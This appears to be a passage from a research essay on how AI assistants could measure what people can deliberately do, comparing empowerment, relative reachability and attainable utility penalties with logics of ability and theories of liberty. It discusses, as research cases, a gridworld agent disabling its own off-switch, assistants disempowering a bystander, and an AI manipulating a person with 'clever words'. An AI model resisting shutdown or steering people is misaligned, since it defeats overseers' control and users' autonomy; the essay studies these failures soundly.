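These experiments withheld information from the assistant but did not vary what the person knew. The copilot could not see the landing site, and the language model that chose the programming suggestions did not see the problem, though the person had this information in each case. Du and colleagues also tested copilots with several kinds of flawed simulated pilot. One took a wrong action 30% of the time, and its success rate rose from 8.5% to 30.7% with the empowerment bonus. Another repeated its previous action 85% of the time and gained nothing (38.4% without the bonus, 37.3% with it). These pilots carried out their intentions badly. A pilot who confused the left and right thrusters would be a different test, because her mistakes would be consistent.

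An experiment on knowledge could use the panel almost unchanged. A large group of people would each get one press, half of them with correct labels on the buttons and half with no labels. The experimenter would give each person a target outcome and pay them for producing it. For some people the target would be equally likely to be any of the eight outcomes, and for others it would always be one of the same two, which separates what people know from what they have reason to want. Nearly everyone with labels should hit the target, compared with about one in eight people without them. A score that measures deliberate options should depend on the labels and not on which outcomes are paid for. By the reasoning above, the random-action estimate would not change with either, and the behaviour-based estimate would fall when people with labels had only two targets but stay high for people who guessed.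 In a second stage, an assistant could choose between labelling the eight buttons and wiring up a ninth, and the experimenter could compare the choices that different training methods produce.

### One person's score

All three methods also compute the score for a single person, so it leaves out the assistant's effects on anyone else. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) placed a bystander in a gridworld with the user, both simulated, and found that an assistant maximising the user's empowerment could substantially reduce the bystander's influence and rewards. The revised version, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, reports rates for 400 random layouts, using an assistant that moved at random as the comparison. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In some layouts the assistant stopped on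 the square the bystander was trying to reach, and in others it left her shut in a corner because freeing her did not benefit the user.

Even assistants that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 49% to 96% of layouts, and the figure was highest when they could freeze her in place. Of the 106 layouts where the bystander had been disempowered, adding the two people's scores together raised her empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. An assistant that labelled one person's buttons in a language only she could read would raise the same question of whether helping one person disempowers another, even if its score took account of what she knew.

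### Is empowerment all an assistant needs?

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay by Cannell (2022), makes the boldest case for the approach. It argues that whatever people turn out to want in the long run, they will nearly always do better with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence. A safe AI would therefore need only to empower people to pursue their own goals, without a detailed model of human values.

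The essay does distinguish what is possible from what someone could work out. Anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain fairly short strings of characters. Counting every possible action would treat that money as already yours, although nobody could feasibly compute the right string. Cannell's remedy is to count only states the agent is likely to be able to reach, given a realistic model of its own limits. An assistant would need a model of the person's limits instead. Cannell expects an AI to assume at first that other minds are like its own, until it has evidence of how they differ. An assistant that started this way could credit a person with every option the assistant itself could find.

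Cannell also explains why later researchers often measure influence on the state of the world rather than on the agent's senses. An agent that maximises influence over its own input can do very well in front of a mirror, where every movement produces a visible change. The three training methods measure states, which avoids this problem. But they also count results the person never perceives, so they omit the "visible" condition in the original definition, the only part that took her point of view into account.

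Readers objected that such an AI would aim for people to gather resources and never spend them. Cannell accepted that a long view favours saving, and suggested adjusting how heavily the AI discounts the future, or using learned human values for the short term. One reader asked how the formula would distinguish between two cases. In the first, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday, which would be good. In the second, it spends Monday brainwashing her to be more power-hungry, so that from Tuesday on she gathers more resources herself.

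Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would create the wealth more effectively by itself than by turning someone into a person who could. Cannell may often be right about which plan works better, but gives no reason why brainwashing would score badly when it does work. The essay also describes using "clever words" to steer people towards greater empowerment as a fairly easy gain. A score based on random actions offers some protection, since at any single moment it does not depend on what the person wants. But the 2020 and 2024 methods both add up her scores over time. If she acquires a new desire for power, she will tend to move into positions with more options, and her total will rise whether or not she would have agreed to the change.

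## Reachability and attainable utility: options counted from the machine's side

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are penalties for a machine that already has another job, such as carrying a box across a room.

### States that become harder to reach

Krakovna and colleagues start with the *reachability* of one state from another:

R(x; y) = max over policies of the expected value of γᴺ

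Here N is the number of steps from state x to state y, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes slow routes count for less. If γ is 0.99, a state exactly ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. A state that no actions can bring about has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, speed doesn't matter, and R is the best available chance of ever reaching y.

The penalty compares the current state, s, with a baseline state, s′, which represents how things would otherwise have stood:

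d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Only states that have become harder to reach count toward the penalty. The designer multiplies d by a weight and subtracts the result from the task reward, so a robot can still break eggs if the reward for making the omelette is large enough.

In one gridworld test, a box stands between a robot and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right. The robot can push it back from there, but then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets the robot restore the original state exactly. A penalty based only on restoring that state is the same for both routes, and the robot took the short one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one, because pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere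 unreachable.

Unlike empowerment, relative reachability also registers which options disappear. If a robot rewired the third button to turn on a radio instead of calling the nurse, the panel would still have eight outcomes, so the person's empowerment would still be 3 bits, but relative reachability would fall for every state with a nurse in it. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with a robot that replaces a dish of sushi with a vase.

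### Choosing a baseline

Using the machine's starting state as the baseline, the obvious choice, gives the machine a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot with this baseline took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the machine had never acted. This stops the interference but can lead the machine to undo its own work. One robot earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the penalty kept growing while the vase was intact.

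Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. To detect delayed effects, the machine simulates what would happen in both cases if it then stayed idle. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline.

Under this baseline, a machine never incurs a penalty for doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a drawback with a machine driving along a winding road. The car would crash if the machine did nothing, so the machine gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if a machine has been reading the panel's labels aloud to someone who can't see them, it can stop at any moment without a penalty, even though she loses every deliberate option she had.

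### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. For each goal *i*, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the machine could expect to collect if it took action a in state s and acted perfectly afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

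and the machine's new reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight on the penalty. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The auxiliary goals need not include the one the designers should have given the machine. Turner and colleagues found that five randomly generated goals were enough to make the machine cautious. They infer that the ability to pursue one goal tends to correlate with the ability to pursue others.

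The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with a gridworld in which the machine will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within its first two steps. Staying on lets the machine pursue more goals, so disabling the switch would carry no penalty if only losses counted.

The same gridworld shows what can go wrong when values are calculated as if the machine will behave perfectly. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the machine stays on, and γ is 0.996, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Disabling the switch immediately has a value of 250. Doing nothing has a value of 249, because the calculation treats the machine as certain to disable the switch on the next step instead. The penalty is therefore 1, although the machine is really choosing between staying on and shutting down. Turner and colleagues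 fixed this by simulating several idle steps before comparing the values.

With that correction, their method got the best possible result in all five of their gridworlds. The original form of relative reachability failed the off-switch and rescued-vase tests. Turner and colleagues attributed both failures to its baseline and to the fact that it ignored gains, and they expected it to pass with their own design choices. Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of measures and baselines on their sushi, vase and box gridworlds, and both measures did well on all three with the stepwise baseline.

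Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then moved to larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. Using a single random auxiliary goal, the machine completed its task while avoiding many side effects. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described such penalties as limited to relatively simple environments, particularly because they require the machine to observe the state. Some researchers have changed individual parts of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative changes.

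Neither measure gives a machine a reason to label the buttons. Relative reachability ignores gains, and attainable utility preservation penalises them. If the labels can't be removed, relative reachability also penalises adding them, because the machine can no longer reach any state with a blank panel.

### The machine's options and the person's

Both formulas take the maximum over the machine's own policies. A person appears in them, if at all, as part of the environment, like the conveyor belt. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) describes the two methods as considering only the agent's own future abilities, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same observation about attainable utility preservation. A robot that moved the panel to a high shelf the person couldn't reach would lose nothing under either formula if it could reach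 the shelf itself.

Counting options from the machine's side fits the original purpose, which was to let designers correct a machine's goal later. It can also help someone at the blank panel. If the machine can still call the nurse, she can ask it to without knowing which button to press. But this works only if the machine is present and does what she asks, and if she thinks to ask for a nurse.

A designer could put the person's policies into the formula instead of the machine's. Heitzig and Potham do something related in their measure of human power, which they call a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility. But changing whose actions count is not enough to account for what the person knows. If R is the maximum over everything the person could do, the nurse has a reachability of 1 even in the room with blank buttons, because pressing the third button works even if she has no reason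 to choose it.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) dropped the assumption that other people behave perfectly. Its robot uses a simulated kitchen before another cook does, and the robot's reward includes an estimate of how well that cook will do, given her likely behaviour. In one test, a robot without this addition left the fridge open and spoiled the food, so the next cook could not make her salad. The paper also tested a robot that simulated doing the next cook's task itself, much like the earlier methods. This robot behaved just as considerately when it and the cook had the same abilities, but sometimes caused harm when their abilities differed.

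Their estimate gives each state a single value, which works for a cook who can see everything. Klassen and colleagues explain in their 2023 paper that this fails for someone who sees only part of the state. Her actions depend on what she has observed, so the same physical state can have different values for her.

They tested this in another simulated kitchen. The floor was wet, which the person couldn't see, but there was a warning sign. A robot that assumed she could see everything walked over the sign and knocked it down, because someone who can see the water doesn't need a sign. She slipped, which carried a penalty of 10 points. A robot that took account of what she would observe went around the sign and took a 2-point penalty itself.

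In a different test, the robot had taken dishes and utensils out of two closed cupboards. The robot that assumed she could see everything put them all in the cupboard nearer to her, which would have saved steps for someone who could see through the doors. But she went to the utensils' old cupboard first and lost a point. A robot with no concern for her put everything in the other cupboard, and she lost 7 points if she wanted the dishes. If she was someone who checks only one cupboard, she never found them. The robot that considered what she knew returned everything to its original place.

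Klassen and colleagues wrote the simulated people's behaviour by hand, so these tests illustrate the problem without measuring how often it would occur. But they show that a robot can take a person's future into account and still harm her because it assumes she knows what it knows.

### Same dynamics, different beliefs

The panel is one case of a more general argument:

1. A score of this kind depends only on the dynamics (the transition probabilities), the available actions and the best policies.
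2. Two worlds can agree on all of these and differ only in what a person believes.
3. The two worlds then get the same score.
4. Yet the person can deliberately bring about different things in them.

If all four are true, the score does not measure what she can deliberately bring about.

The formulas support premise 1. They also contain a discount factor, a baseline rule and, for attainable utility, auxiliary goals, but the designer chooses these and can keep them the same in both worlds. The best policies add no information, since they follow from the goals, the actions and the dynamics. The argument may not apply to looser variants of these measures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the optimal values with any scores overseers might give, and one of those scores could concern what people know.

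Premise 3 follows from the first two, because a formula gives the same result for the same inputs. The labelled and blank rooms illustrate premise 4, on any view that doesn't count a lucky guess as a deliberate choice.

Premise 2 is harder to defend. In a model built around the machine's actions, the person's behaviour is part of the environment, so it affects the transition probabilities. If she feels ill, she presses the third button in the labelled room but might press any button in the other. The machine therefore faces different dynamics in the two rooms. If it could get a nurse only by waiting for her to press the button, its own score could differ too.

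This counts her knowledge only as something the machine can use. If the machine can press a button before she does, it can bring about any of the eight outcomes in either room, and what she knows doesn't affect whether they are reachable. Once the formula takes the maximum over *her* actions, it no longer uses a prediction of what she will do, so her beliefs don't affect the result at all.

### Putting beliefs into the state

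The strongest reply to premise 2 is that beliefs are physical facts. A person's knowledge depends on the condition of her brain, and a state is supposed to be complete. If she believes different things in the two rooms, the rooms are in different states, and a model that treats them as identical has left something out. On this view, the designer should add her beliefs to the state and keep the formula.

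The reply is correct about what a state can contain, and adding beliefs makes some losses visible. Suppose a sheet of paper lies beside the blank panel, and the state records three things: whether the sheet is intact or burnt, whether the person knows what is written on it, and whether the panel is untouched or locked on one of its eight outcomes. That gives 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 states. The policies can include reading the sheet, burning it and pressing one button. The machine burns the sheet before anyone has read it, and nobody can recover the contents. With γ equal to 1 and an unburnt sheet as the baseline, relative reachability gives these penalties:

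| Written on the sheet | Penalty for burning it | Outcomes still reachable | Deliberate options lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wiring of the panel | 27/36 = 0.75 | 8 | 8 |
| The panel's serial number | 27/36 = 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Nothing | 9/36 = 0.25 | 8 | 0 |

The penalty for burning the wiring diagram is three times the penalty for burning a blank sheet, because burning the diagram also rules out every state in which she knows the wiring. If the state didn't include beliefs, the two penalties would be equal. The reply therefore partly succeeds, because a machine with this penalty has an extra reason not to destroy the only copy of a manual.

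But the penalty for burning the serial number is as large as the penalty for burning the wiring diagram, though losing the serial number takes away nothing she could do on purpose. The penalty counts the states in which she knows something and doesn't measure what that knowledge lets her choose. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Suitable weights could make the wiring diagram count for more than the serial number, but someone would have to judge which knowledge is useful, because the formula doesn't determine that.

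The other limitation is in the column that stays at 8. All eight outcomes remain reachable after the wiring diagram has burnt, because she can still press any button. The state now records that she doesn't know about the third button, but the maximum still ranges over every policy, including the one that presses it. To remove that policy, a designer would have to restrict the policies themselves, for example to those that depend only on what she has observed.

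So premise 2 has to be more specific, because two worlds with the same complete state can't differ in belief. They can still match in everything that determines whether the nurse is reachable and differ in whether the person knows how to call the nurse. The nurse's reachability is 1 in both worlds, so the argument still applies to each option taken separately, even where the added belief states make the total scores differ.

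### Changes of belief that the machine could undo

Adding beliefs to the state doesn't guarantee a penalty for making someone ignorant, either. With γ equal to 1, relative reachability penalises only irreversible changes. Suppose the machine peels off the labels and keeps a record of where they belong. It could put them back, so every state in which the person knows the wiring is still reachable, and the penalty is zero. The penalty is also zero if the machine tells her something false that it could later correct. This holds even if the machine never intends to put the labels back or correct the lie, because the formula measures what the machine could reach by taking the best available actions.

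With γ below 1, the delay lowers reachability, but often very little. If it takes two steps to restore the labels and γ is 0.99, the reachability of those states falls by about 2%, while a permanent loss would reduce it to zero. Attainable utility preservation has a similar weakness. If an auxiliary goal rewards each step on which she knows the wiring, a machine that could restore the labels quickly loses only a few steps' worth of reward.

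The idle simulations in the stepwise baseline could catch this harm. If the machine peeled off the labels and then did nothing, she might press the wrong button and lock the panel before learning the wiring, which would differ from the future in which the labels stayed on. But to predict what she would press in each case, the machine needs a model of how her beliefs guide her actions. Even then, the penalty would reflect the different outcome rather than her lost ability to choose one.

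Including beliefs in the state would also be difficult in practice. Krakovna and colleagues' exact method computes reachability between every pair of states, and they say it is not tractable beyond gridworlds. Suppose the person could only be certain of one of the 40,320 possible wirings or have no opinion. Her beliefs and the panel's nine conditions would still give 362,889 states and more than 130 billion pairs. Allowing for degrees of confidence would add many more. As Klassen and colleagues note, what someone believes is largely unobservable, so the machine would also have to estimate which of these states it was in.

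*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation to machines that can't observe the full state. The new penalty measures how much an action changes the values that the assistant *expects* a set of auxiliary functions to have, given its beliefs about the state. These beliefs are the assistant's own, so if it knows the wiring in both rooms and the auxiliary functions concern only the panel, its penalty is the same whether or not the person has labels. A separate part of the assistant's reward requires every message it sends to be true. That discourages it from telling her that the tea button calls the nurse, but it could also meet the requirement by telling her nothing.

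## What it takes to be able to choose an option deliberately

Limiting a person's plans to those that depend only on what she has observed doesn't rule out "press the third button" at the blank panel, because that plan doesn't depend on any observation. So an exact account of deliberate options also has to specify what would give her a reason to choose a plan.

### Five ways to lack an option

A person stands in front of a safe with a five-digit code. She can press every key and knows that one of the 100,000 possible codes opens it, but she doesn't know which one.

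Someone else is in a room where a bookcase on wheels hides a door. A gentle push would uncover the door, but it has not occurred to her that there might be one, so this is *unawareness* rather than uncertainty.

The board game Hex is a stranger case. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. One tries to connect the left and right edges with an unbroken chain, and the other tries to connect the top and bottom. A game of Hex can't end in a draw, so one of the players must have a strategy that wins whatever the other does. In the late 1940s John Nash showed that the first player has it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy as though she were moving second. An extra stone never hurts a player in Hex, so she would win too, which is impossible because only one player can win. The proof doesn't show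 which moves to make. Computers have found winning strategies for small boards, but nobody can state one for large boards.

Two more cases are closer to everyday life. A woman who has locked herself out sits on her doorstep for an hour because she has forgotten that she left a spare key with her neighbour last year. She would remember at once if anyone mentioned the neighbour. Another woman has a fever, and tablets on her shelf would bring it down, but the label has washed off the bottle. She knows how to swallow a tablet, but she doesn't know what these tablets do.

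These cases separate five conditions that an outcome can meet:

1. *Physically possible:* some sequence of her possible actions would bring it about.
2. *Known to be possible:* she knows that some sequence would.
3. *Known how:* she knows of a particular plan that would.
4. *Likely to come to mind:* she tends to think of it when she has a use for it.
5. *Understood:* she knows enough about it, including its consequences, to choose it for reasons.

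To reach a step on this scale, an outcome must also meet the conditions before it.

| Case | Outcome | First condition it fails | What she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door behind the bookcase | Leaving by that door | Known to be possible | News that the door exists |
| Safe | Opening it | Known how | The code |
| Hex on a large board | Winning against any opponent | Known how | An enormous amount of calculation |
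| Spare key | Getting into the house | Likely to come to mind | A reminder |
| Unlabelled tablets | Taking one | Understood | An explanation of what they do |

The person at the safe and the Hex player fail the same condition for different reasons. The person at the safe lacks a fact, the code, which no amount of thought would reveal. The Hex player knows the rules and can see the whole board, so she lacks only the reasoning.

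In the tablet example, the first condition that an outcome fails depends on how one describes the outcome. Swallowing one tablet would achieve both "taking a tablet from that bottle" and "bringing down the fever". The first description fails only the last condition, but the second fails an earlier one, because she doesn't know which of the things in the house would bring down the fever, or perhaps that any of them would.

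An option is deliberate if it meets the first three conditions. The woman on the doorstep has a deliberate option of getting in because what she knows gives her good grounds for going next door. Someone measuring what people can do under pressure might reasonably require the fourth condition too. The fifth matters when an option has hidden consequences. If the button marked "nurse" also adds £200 to the bill, someone unaware of the charge can call the nurse on purpose without choosing to spend £200. Nobody foresees every consequence of an act, so the fifth condition is a matter of degree.

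### Knowing that some plan works

Logicians have studied the safe closely because it exposed a flaw in their account of ability. Alternating-time Temporal Logic is a formal language for stating what someone can bring about no matter what everyone else does. In its original form, a strategy could assign a different action to every complete state of the world. *Constructive Knowledge*, by Jamroga and Ågotnes, illustrates the flaw with a bank robber who doesn't know the code of a safe. A banker changes the code from time to time, and a wrong attempt locks the robber in the vault. The original logic implies that he can open the safe, because this strategy succeeds: if the code is 00000, type 00000; if it is 00001, type 00001; and so on. But he can't follow the strategy, because he doesn't know which code is set.

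The usual remedy is to allow only *uniform* strategies, also called information-limited policies, which prescribe the same action in situations the agent can't tell apart. But suppose the banker sets the code to 23087 and leaves. "Type 23087 whatever happens" is a uniform strategy, and it opens the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind would work, but he doesn't know which one.

Jamroga and Ågotnes also use a version with only two possible codes. Before the banker sets the code, no uniform strategy is certain to open the safe, but once he has set it, there is one. If ability only requires such a strategy to exist, the robber is unable to open the safe now but will be able to in a moment, without having learned anything. Similarly, the empowerment score at the blank panel depends on whether the model contains the actual wiring.

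Both problems come from the order of two phrases. Writing K for "she knows that", one can say either of these:

K (there is a plan *p* such that *p* works)

There is a plan *p* such that K (*p* works)

Philosophers call the first of these knowledge *de dicto*, about a statement, and the second knowledge *de re*, about a particular thing. With the safe, the robber has only de dicto knowledge. Jamroga and Ågotnes distinguish four levels of ability, from weakest to strongest:

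- He might happen to act in a way that achieves the goal.
- There is a strategy he could carry out that achieves it, whether or not he knows this.
- He knows that there is such a strategy.
- He knows of a particular strategy that it works.

They consider the last level especially important and natural, but think all four are useful. Other logicians have not settled on one level either. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) sets out three versions of the logic, corresponding to the last three levels.

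The test for de re knowledge is whether a single plan succeeds in every state the person considers possible. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) calls this "subjective" ability and contrasts it with "objective" ability, where the plan only has to succeed in the actual state. In bridge, for example, a player looks for a way to win against every hand her opponents might hold. At the blank panel, each button calls the nurse in only 5,040 of the 40,320 possible wirings, so the person has the objective ability to call the nurse but not the subjective one.

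### Betting on a coin

Philosophers of action reached much the same distinction in a different way. *Doing Without Action Types* (Duijf, Broersen and colleagues, 2021) separates *causal* ability from *epistemic* ability, which requires knowledge. Someone who may take one card from a face-down pack has the causal ability to pick the queen of diamonds, but not the epistemic ability, because they don't know which card it is.

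*Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) gives two examples in which one player puts a coin on the table and another bets on whether it lies heads up. The bettor can see the coin in the first game but not in the second. The available bets and their results are the same in both games, but she can win on purpose only in the first.

The two games are hard to tell apart with a formula. "She knows that a winning bet is possible" is true in both. "It is possible for her to bet while knowing that this bet wins" came out false in Horty and Pacuit's models even when she could see the coin, because the models represented her knowledge of the situation but not her knowledge of which bet she was making. Horty and Pacuit therefore added *action types*, such as "bet heads", which she can carry out whichever way up the coin is. She has epistemic ability if there is an available type that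 she knows guarantees a win. Duijf and colleagues show that models without types can give the same answers if they let her know which bet she is making.

### What the logics leave out

These definitions handle the safe well but not the other cases. Jamroga and Ågotnes assume that agents know which actions are available to them, so their models can't represent someone who has never thought of looking behind the bookcase. They also can't represent the woman who forgot her spare key, because an agent in these logics always thinks of everything she knows.

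The game of Hex shows most clearly where Jamroga and Ågotnes's definition of knowledge fails. They call their strong form of knowledge "constructive", after constructive mathematics, which accepts that something exists only when someone can produce it. By that standard, nobody knows how to win on a large board, because Nash's proof that the first player can win doesn't produce a strategy. Under the formal definition, however, the first player does know how to win. She sees every stone, so she considers only one state possible, and a strategy that wins from that state counts as one she knows. The definition accounts for gaps in what people have observed, but it assumes that they have worked out everything that follows from what they know.

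This definition of ability also requires certainty. If the person in the labelled room thinks there is any chance the labels are wrong, she can't be certain that any button will call the nurse, so by this definition she is unable to call the nurse. A usable measure needs either a threshold, such as a 95% chance of success, or a score that rises with the chance of success. Such a measure would take a lot of computation, even for simple plans.

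Whether people can choose an option deliberately also depends on who has to know about it. Jamroga and Ågotnes mention a company whose employees can carry out a production plan that only a consulting firm could have devised. They also describe a gang of robbers who can pool what they know if they can talk beforehand. If they can't, each robber has to identify the same plan and know that the others have identified it too. Suppose one resident of a care home knows four of the panel's eight buttons and another resident knows the other four. Each has four deliberate options, but introducing them could give both of them all eight, without anyone touching the panel.

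### Garnett's argument from counting

Political philosophers face the same problem when they ask how much freedom a person has. Most modern work on measuring freedom belongs to the *negative* tradition, in which only other people can make someone unfree. Against it, Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, argues that nobody can make sense of an amount of liberty without counting ignorance and physical incompetence as obstacles to it. The argument has roughly this form:

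1. Any plausible liberal theory protects freedoms such as freedom of movement and freedom of assembly.
2. Having one of these freedoms means having enough specific liberties of that kind, so it presupposes an amount.
3. There is an amount only if something principled keeps the number of specific liberties finite and prevents double counting.
4. If only other people's interference limits liberty, nothing principled does this.
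5. If ignorance and incompetence also limit liberty, whatever their cause, they do it.
6. So a liberal theory has to treat ignorance and incompetence as obstacles to liberty.

Garnett supports the second premise with the example of a group that may assemble for only five minutes a year, on top of a mountain. The group is free to assemble but doesn't have freedom of assembly. Freedom of assembly also can't require that nothing ever obstructs a group, because two groups can't occupy the same square at the same time. It must therefore require enough freedom to assemble.

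The next three premises respond to three ways in which the count can grow out of control. One is endless subdivision. If someone can raise her arm, she can raise it by twenty centimetres, or ten, or five, and each of these divides further. Carter, a leading theorist of negative liberty, proposes treating space and time as if they came in small equal units, and says that smaller units give a more accurate measurement. Garnett asks what the measurement approximates if the exact number may be infinite. Garnett proposes counting the most specific actions the person can perform. Nobody can move an arm along a path specified down to the subatomic particle, so the subdivision stops at the limit of her control over her body.

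Another problem is that the same action can be described in many ways. With one kick, a footballer may score a goal, score a penalty, win the match and relieve the fans. These must be different liberties, since she could have one without the others. But the kick might also be the only action she performed at the exact moment an asteroid struck Alpha Centauri, and there is no end to such descriptions. Garnett excludes this one because the footballer has no idea how to time a kick to an event she knows nothing about.

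The last problem is deciding which consequences of an action to count. Someone pulls a trigger, fires a bullet, kills an archduke and starts a world war, and the effects continue long after the shooter is dead. Garnett counts only the consequences the shooter could foresee. Carter does too, but Garnett considers this ad hoc in Carter's theory, where ignorance generally doesn't reduce freedom.

Garnett models an account that would meet all three challenges on a simple formula, on which a person is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. This works for the safe, where an attempt would almost certainly fail. It works less well for the blank panel. If she always reaches for the nearest button, and the nearest one happens to call the nurse, she would succeed if she tried, but only by luck. The door behind the bookcase is a harder case, because she would have to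 know about the door to try to leave by it, and if she knew about it she would succeed. The formula therefore counts leaving by the hidden door as a liberty, since imagining the attempt removes the ignorance that was the obstacle. Garnett does not insist on this exact wording and sets aside some complications about trying, but a designer who turned the formula into a test would have to hold the person's knowledge fixed.

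### Testing negative liberty on the safe

Steiner, another theorist in the negative tradition, holds that "freedom is a social relation, not a technological one". On the simplest version of this view, someone who doesn't know the code is still free to open the safe, as long as nobody stops her from pressing the keys. Her ignorance affects only whether she can use that freedom or what it is worth to her.

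Most contemporary negative theorists hold something less stark. As Garnett notes, they accept that ignorance can limit freedom if another person is responsible for it in the right way, and Carter is among them. They disagree about whether that person must have caused the obstacle, intended it or be morally to blame for it. Three safes separate the main positions, on the assumption that keeping a code secret is a way of causing someone not to know it:

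| Why she can't open the safe | Only physical prevention by others counts | Ignorance counts if others caused it | Ignorance always counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner bolted a steel plate over the keypad | Not free | Not free | Not free |
| The owner keeps the code secret | Free | Not free | Not free |
| The owner died and the code was lost | Free | Free | Not free |

Garnett's best-known example is a prison cell with a combination lock. The prisoner is free to enter any numbers she likes, including 7-3-5-1-9-2-8, which happens to be the combination. Carter generally treats one action under two descriptions as one liberty, so that new descriptions can't inflate the count, and entering those numbers is the same action as opening the lock. Garnett concludes that Carter must accept one of two unattractive options: either the prisoner is free to open the lock, and her captors have failed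 to imprison her, or she isn't free to enter the numbers, although nothing prevents it.

Carter can reply that the captors are responsible for the prisoner's ignorance, so they have made her unfree to open the lock. He also makes an exception to his rule when one act causes a further result, as scoring a goal causes the fans' relief. Entering the numbers causes the lock to open, so arguably these are two liberties, and the prisoner can't foresee which numbers will open it. He could therefore conclude that she is free to enter the numbers but not to open the lock, which is surely right. But this reply also applies to the safe whose owner has died, where nobody is to blame for her ignorance. If she isn't free to open that safe, then ignorance alone makes her unfree, as Garnett argues.

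Kramer, a third negative theorist, weights the consequences of an action by how likely they are, as long as "we can confidently assign probabilities". The result depends on whose probabilities the formula uses. An observer who knows the combination gives those seven digits a probability of 1 of opening the lock, while the prisoner gives them one in ten million. A machine that knows the wiring of the panel and uses its own probabilities scores the person's options as the observer would.

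Defenders of negative liberty can also object that Garnett has changed the subject, because abilities are not liberties even if they can be counted this way. Garnett replies that Locke and Hume both defined liberty as a kind of power to act, and doubts that people outside philosophy would describe a man born without legs as free to dance the bolero. The dispute matters less for machines, because a designer who wants to measure what someone can do on purpose doesn't have to call it liberty.

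Who caused the ignorance does matter. If an assistant's score counted only ignorance caused by others, the assistant would lose points for peeling the labels off the panel but gain none for labelling buttons that had always been blank. That might be enough for a safety constraint, but it wouldn't give the assistant a reason to teach anyone anything, whereas Garnett concludes that promoting liberty requires spreading knowledge. It is also harder to tell whether others caused a person's ignorance when an assistant is present. Benn, another philosopher Garnett discusses, held that people may demand a justification when things would have been different but for the "will or the negligence" of someone else. If an assistant could have labelled the buttons in a minute and didn't, the person's continuing ignorance starts to look like the result of the assistant's negligence.

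The two sides also calculate total freedom differently. Steiner, Carter and Kramer divide a person's freedoms by the sum of her freedoms and unfreedoms, while Garnett counts only the freedoms. Suppose an engineer adds a ninth outcome to a panel whose eight buttons are all labelled, and locks the new button. Garnett's count stays at 8, but the proportion drops from 8/8 to 8/9. Maximising the proportion would therefore give a machine a reason not to invent anything it would withhold.

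### Can a count ignore ignorance and still make sense?

Empowerment is a counterexample to Garnett's claim that *only* an account of this kind can produce a coherent amount. If a person's hand is slightly unsteady, its movements can carry only so much information, so dividing them ever more finely doesn't make the score infinite. Redescription doesn't raise the score either, because mutual information doesn't depend on what anyone calls an action or an outcome. Empowerment also includes only the consequences that reach the person's senses within the horizon. The result is a definite number, but it can be the same with or without labels.

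Garnett could reply that the horizon is as arbitrary as Carter's units of space and time. That complaint is fair about the horizon but less so about the senses, since facts about the person determine what she can perceive. Half of Garnett's conclusion does hold for empowerment, because the unsteady hand is a form of physical incompetence. But empowerment also shows that a count can be coherent without treating *ignorance* as an obstacle. The better reason to treat it as one is that, as in the locked cell, a person who has no idea how to get out is not free to leave in any sense that helps her.

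### Where to draw the line

If coherence doesn't determine which condition an outcome must meet, a designer has to choose one. Suppose a new resident in a care home has a panel that can produce eight outcomes. A card lists six of them, and four of those six have labelled buttons. She thinks of three of those four when she has a use for them, and she also knows what a call involves and costs for two of those three.

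| An outcome counts if it is | Outcomes | Bits | A way to add one more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | 8 | 3 | Wire up a ninth button |
| Known to be possible | 6 | 2.6 | Add a line to the card |
| Known how | 4 | 2 | Label another button |
| Likely to come to mind | 3 | 1.6 | Move a label to eye level |
| Understood | 2 | 1 | Explain what a call costs |

Each cut-off suits some purpose. An inspector who wants to know what is possible in the building needs the first row. A family asking whether she could get help tonight needs at least the third, and in an emergency the fourth. If a doctor added a button that released a strong painkiller, most people would want to use the fifth row.

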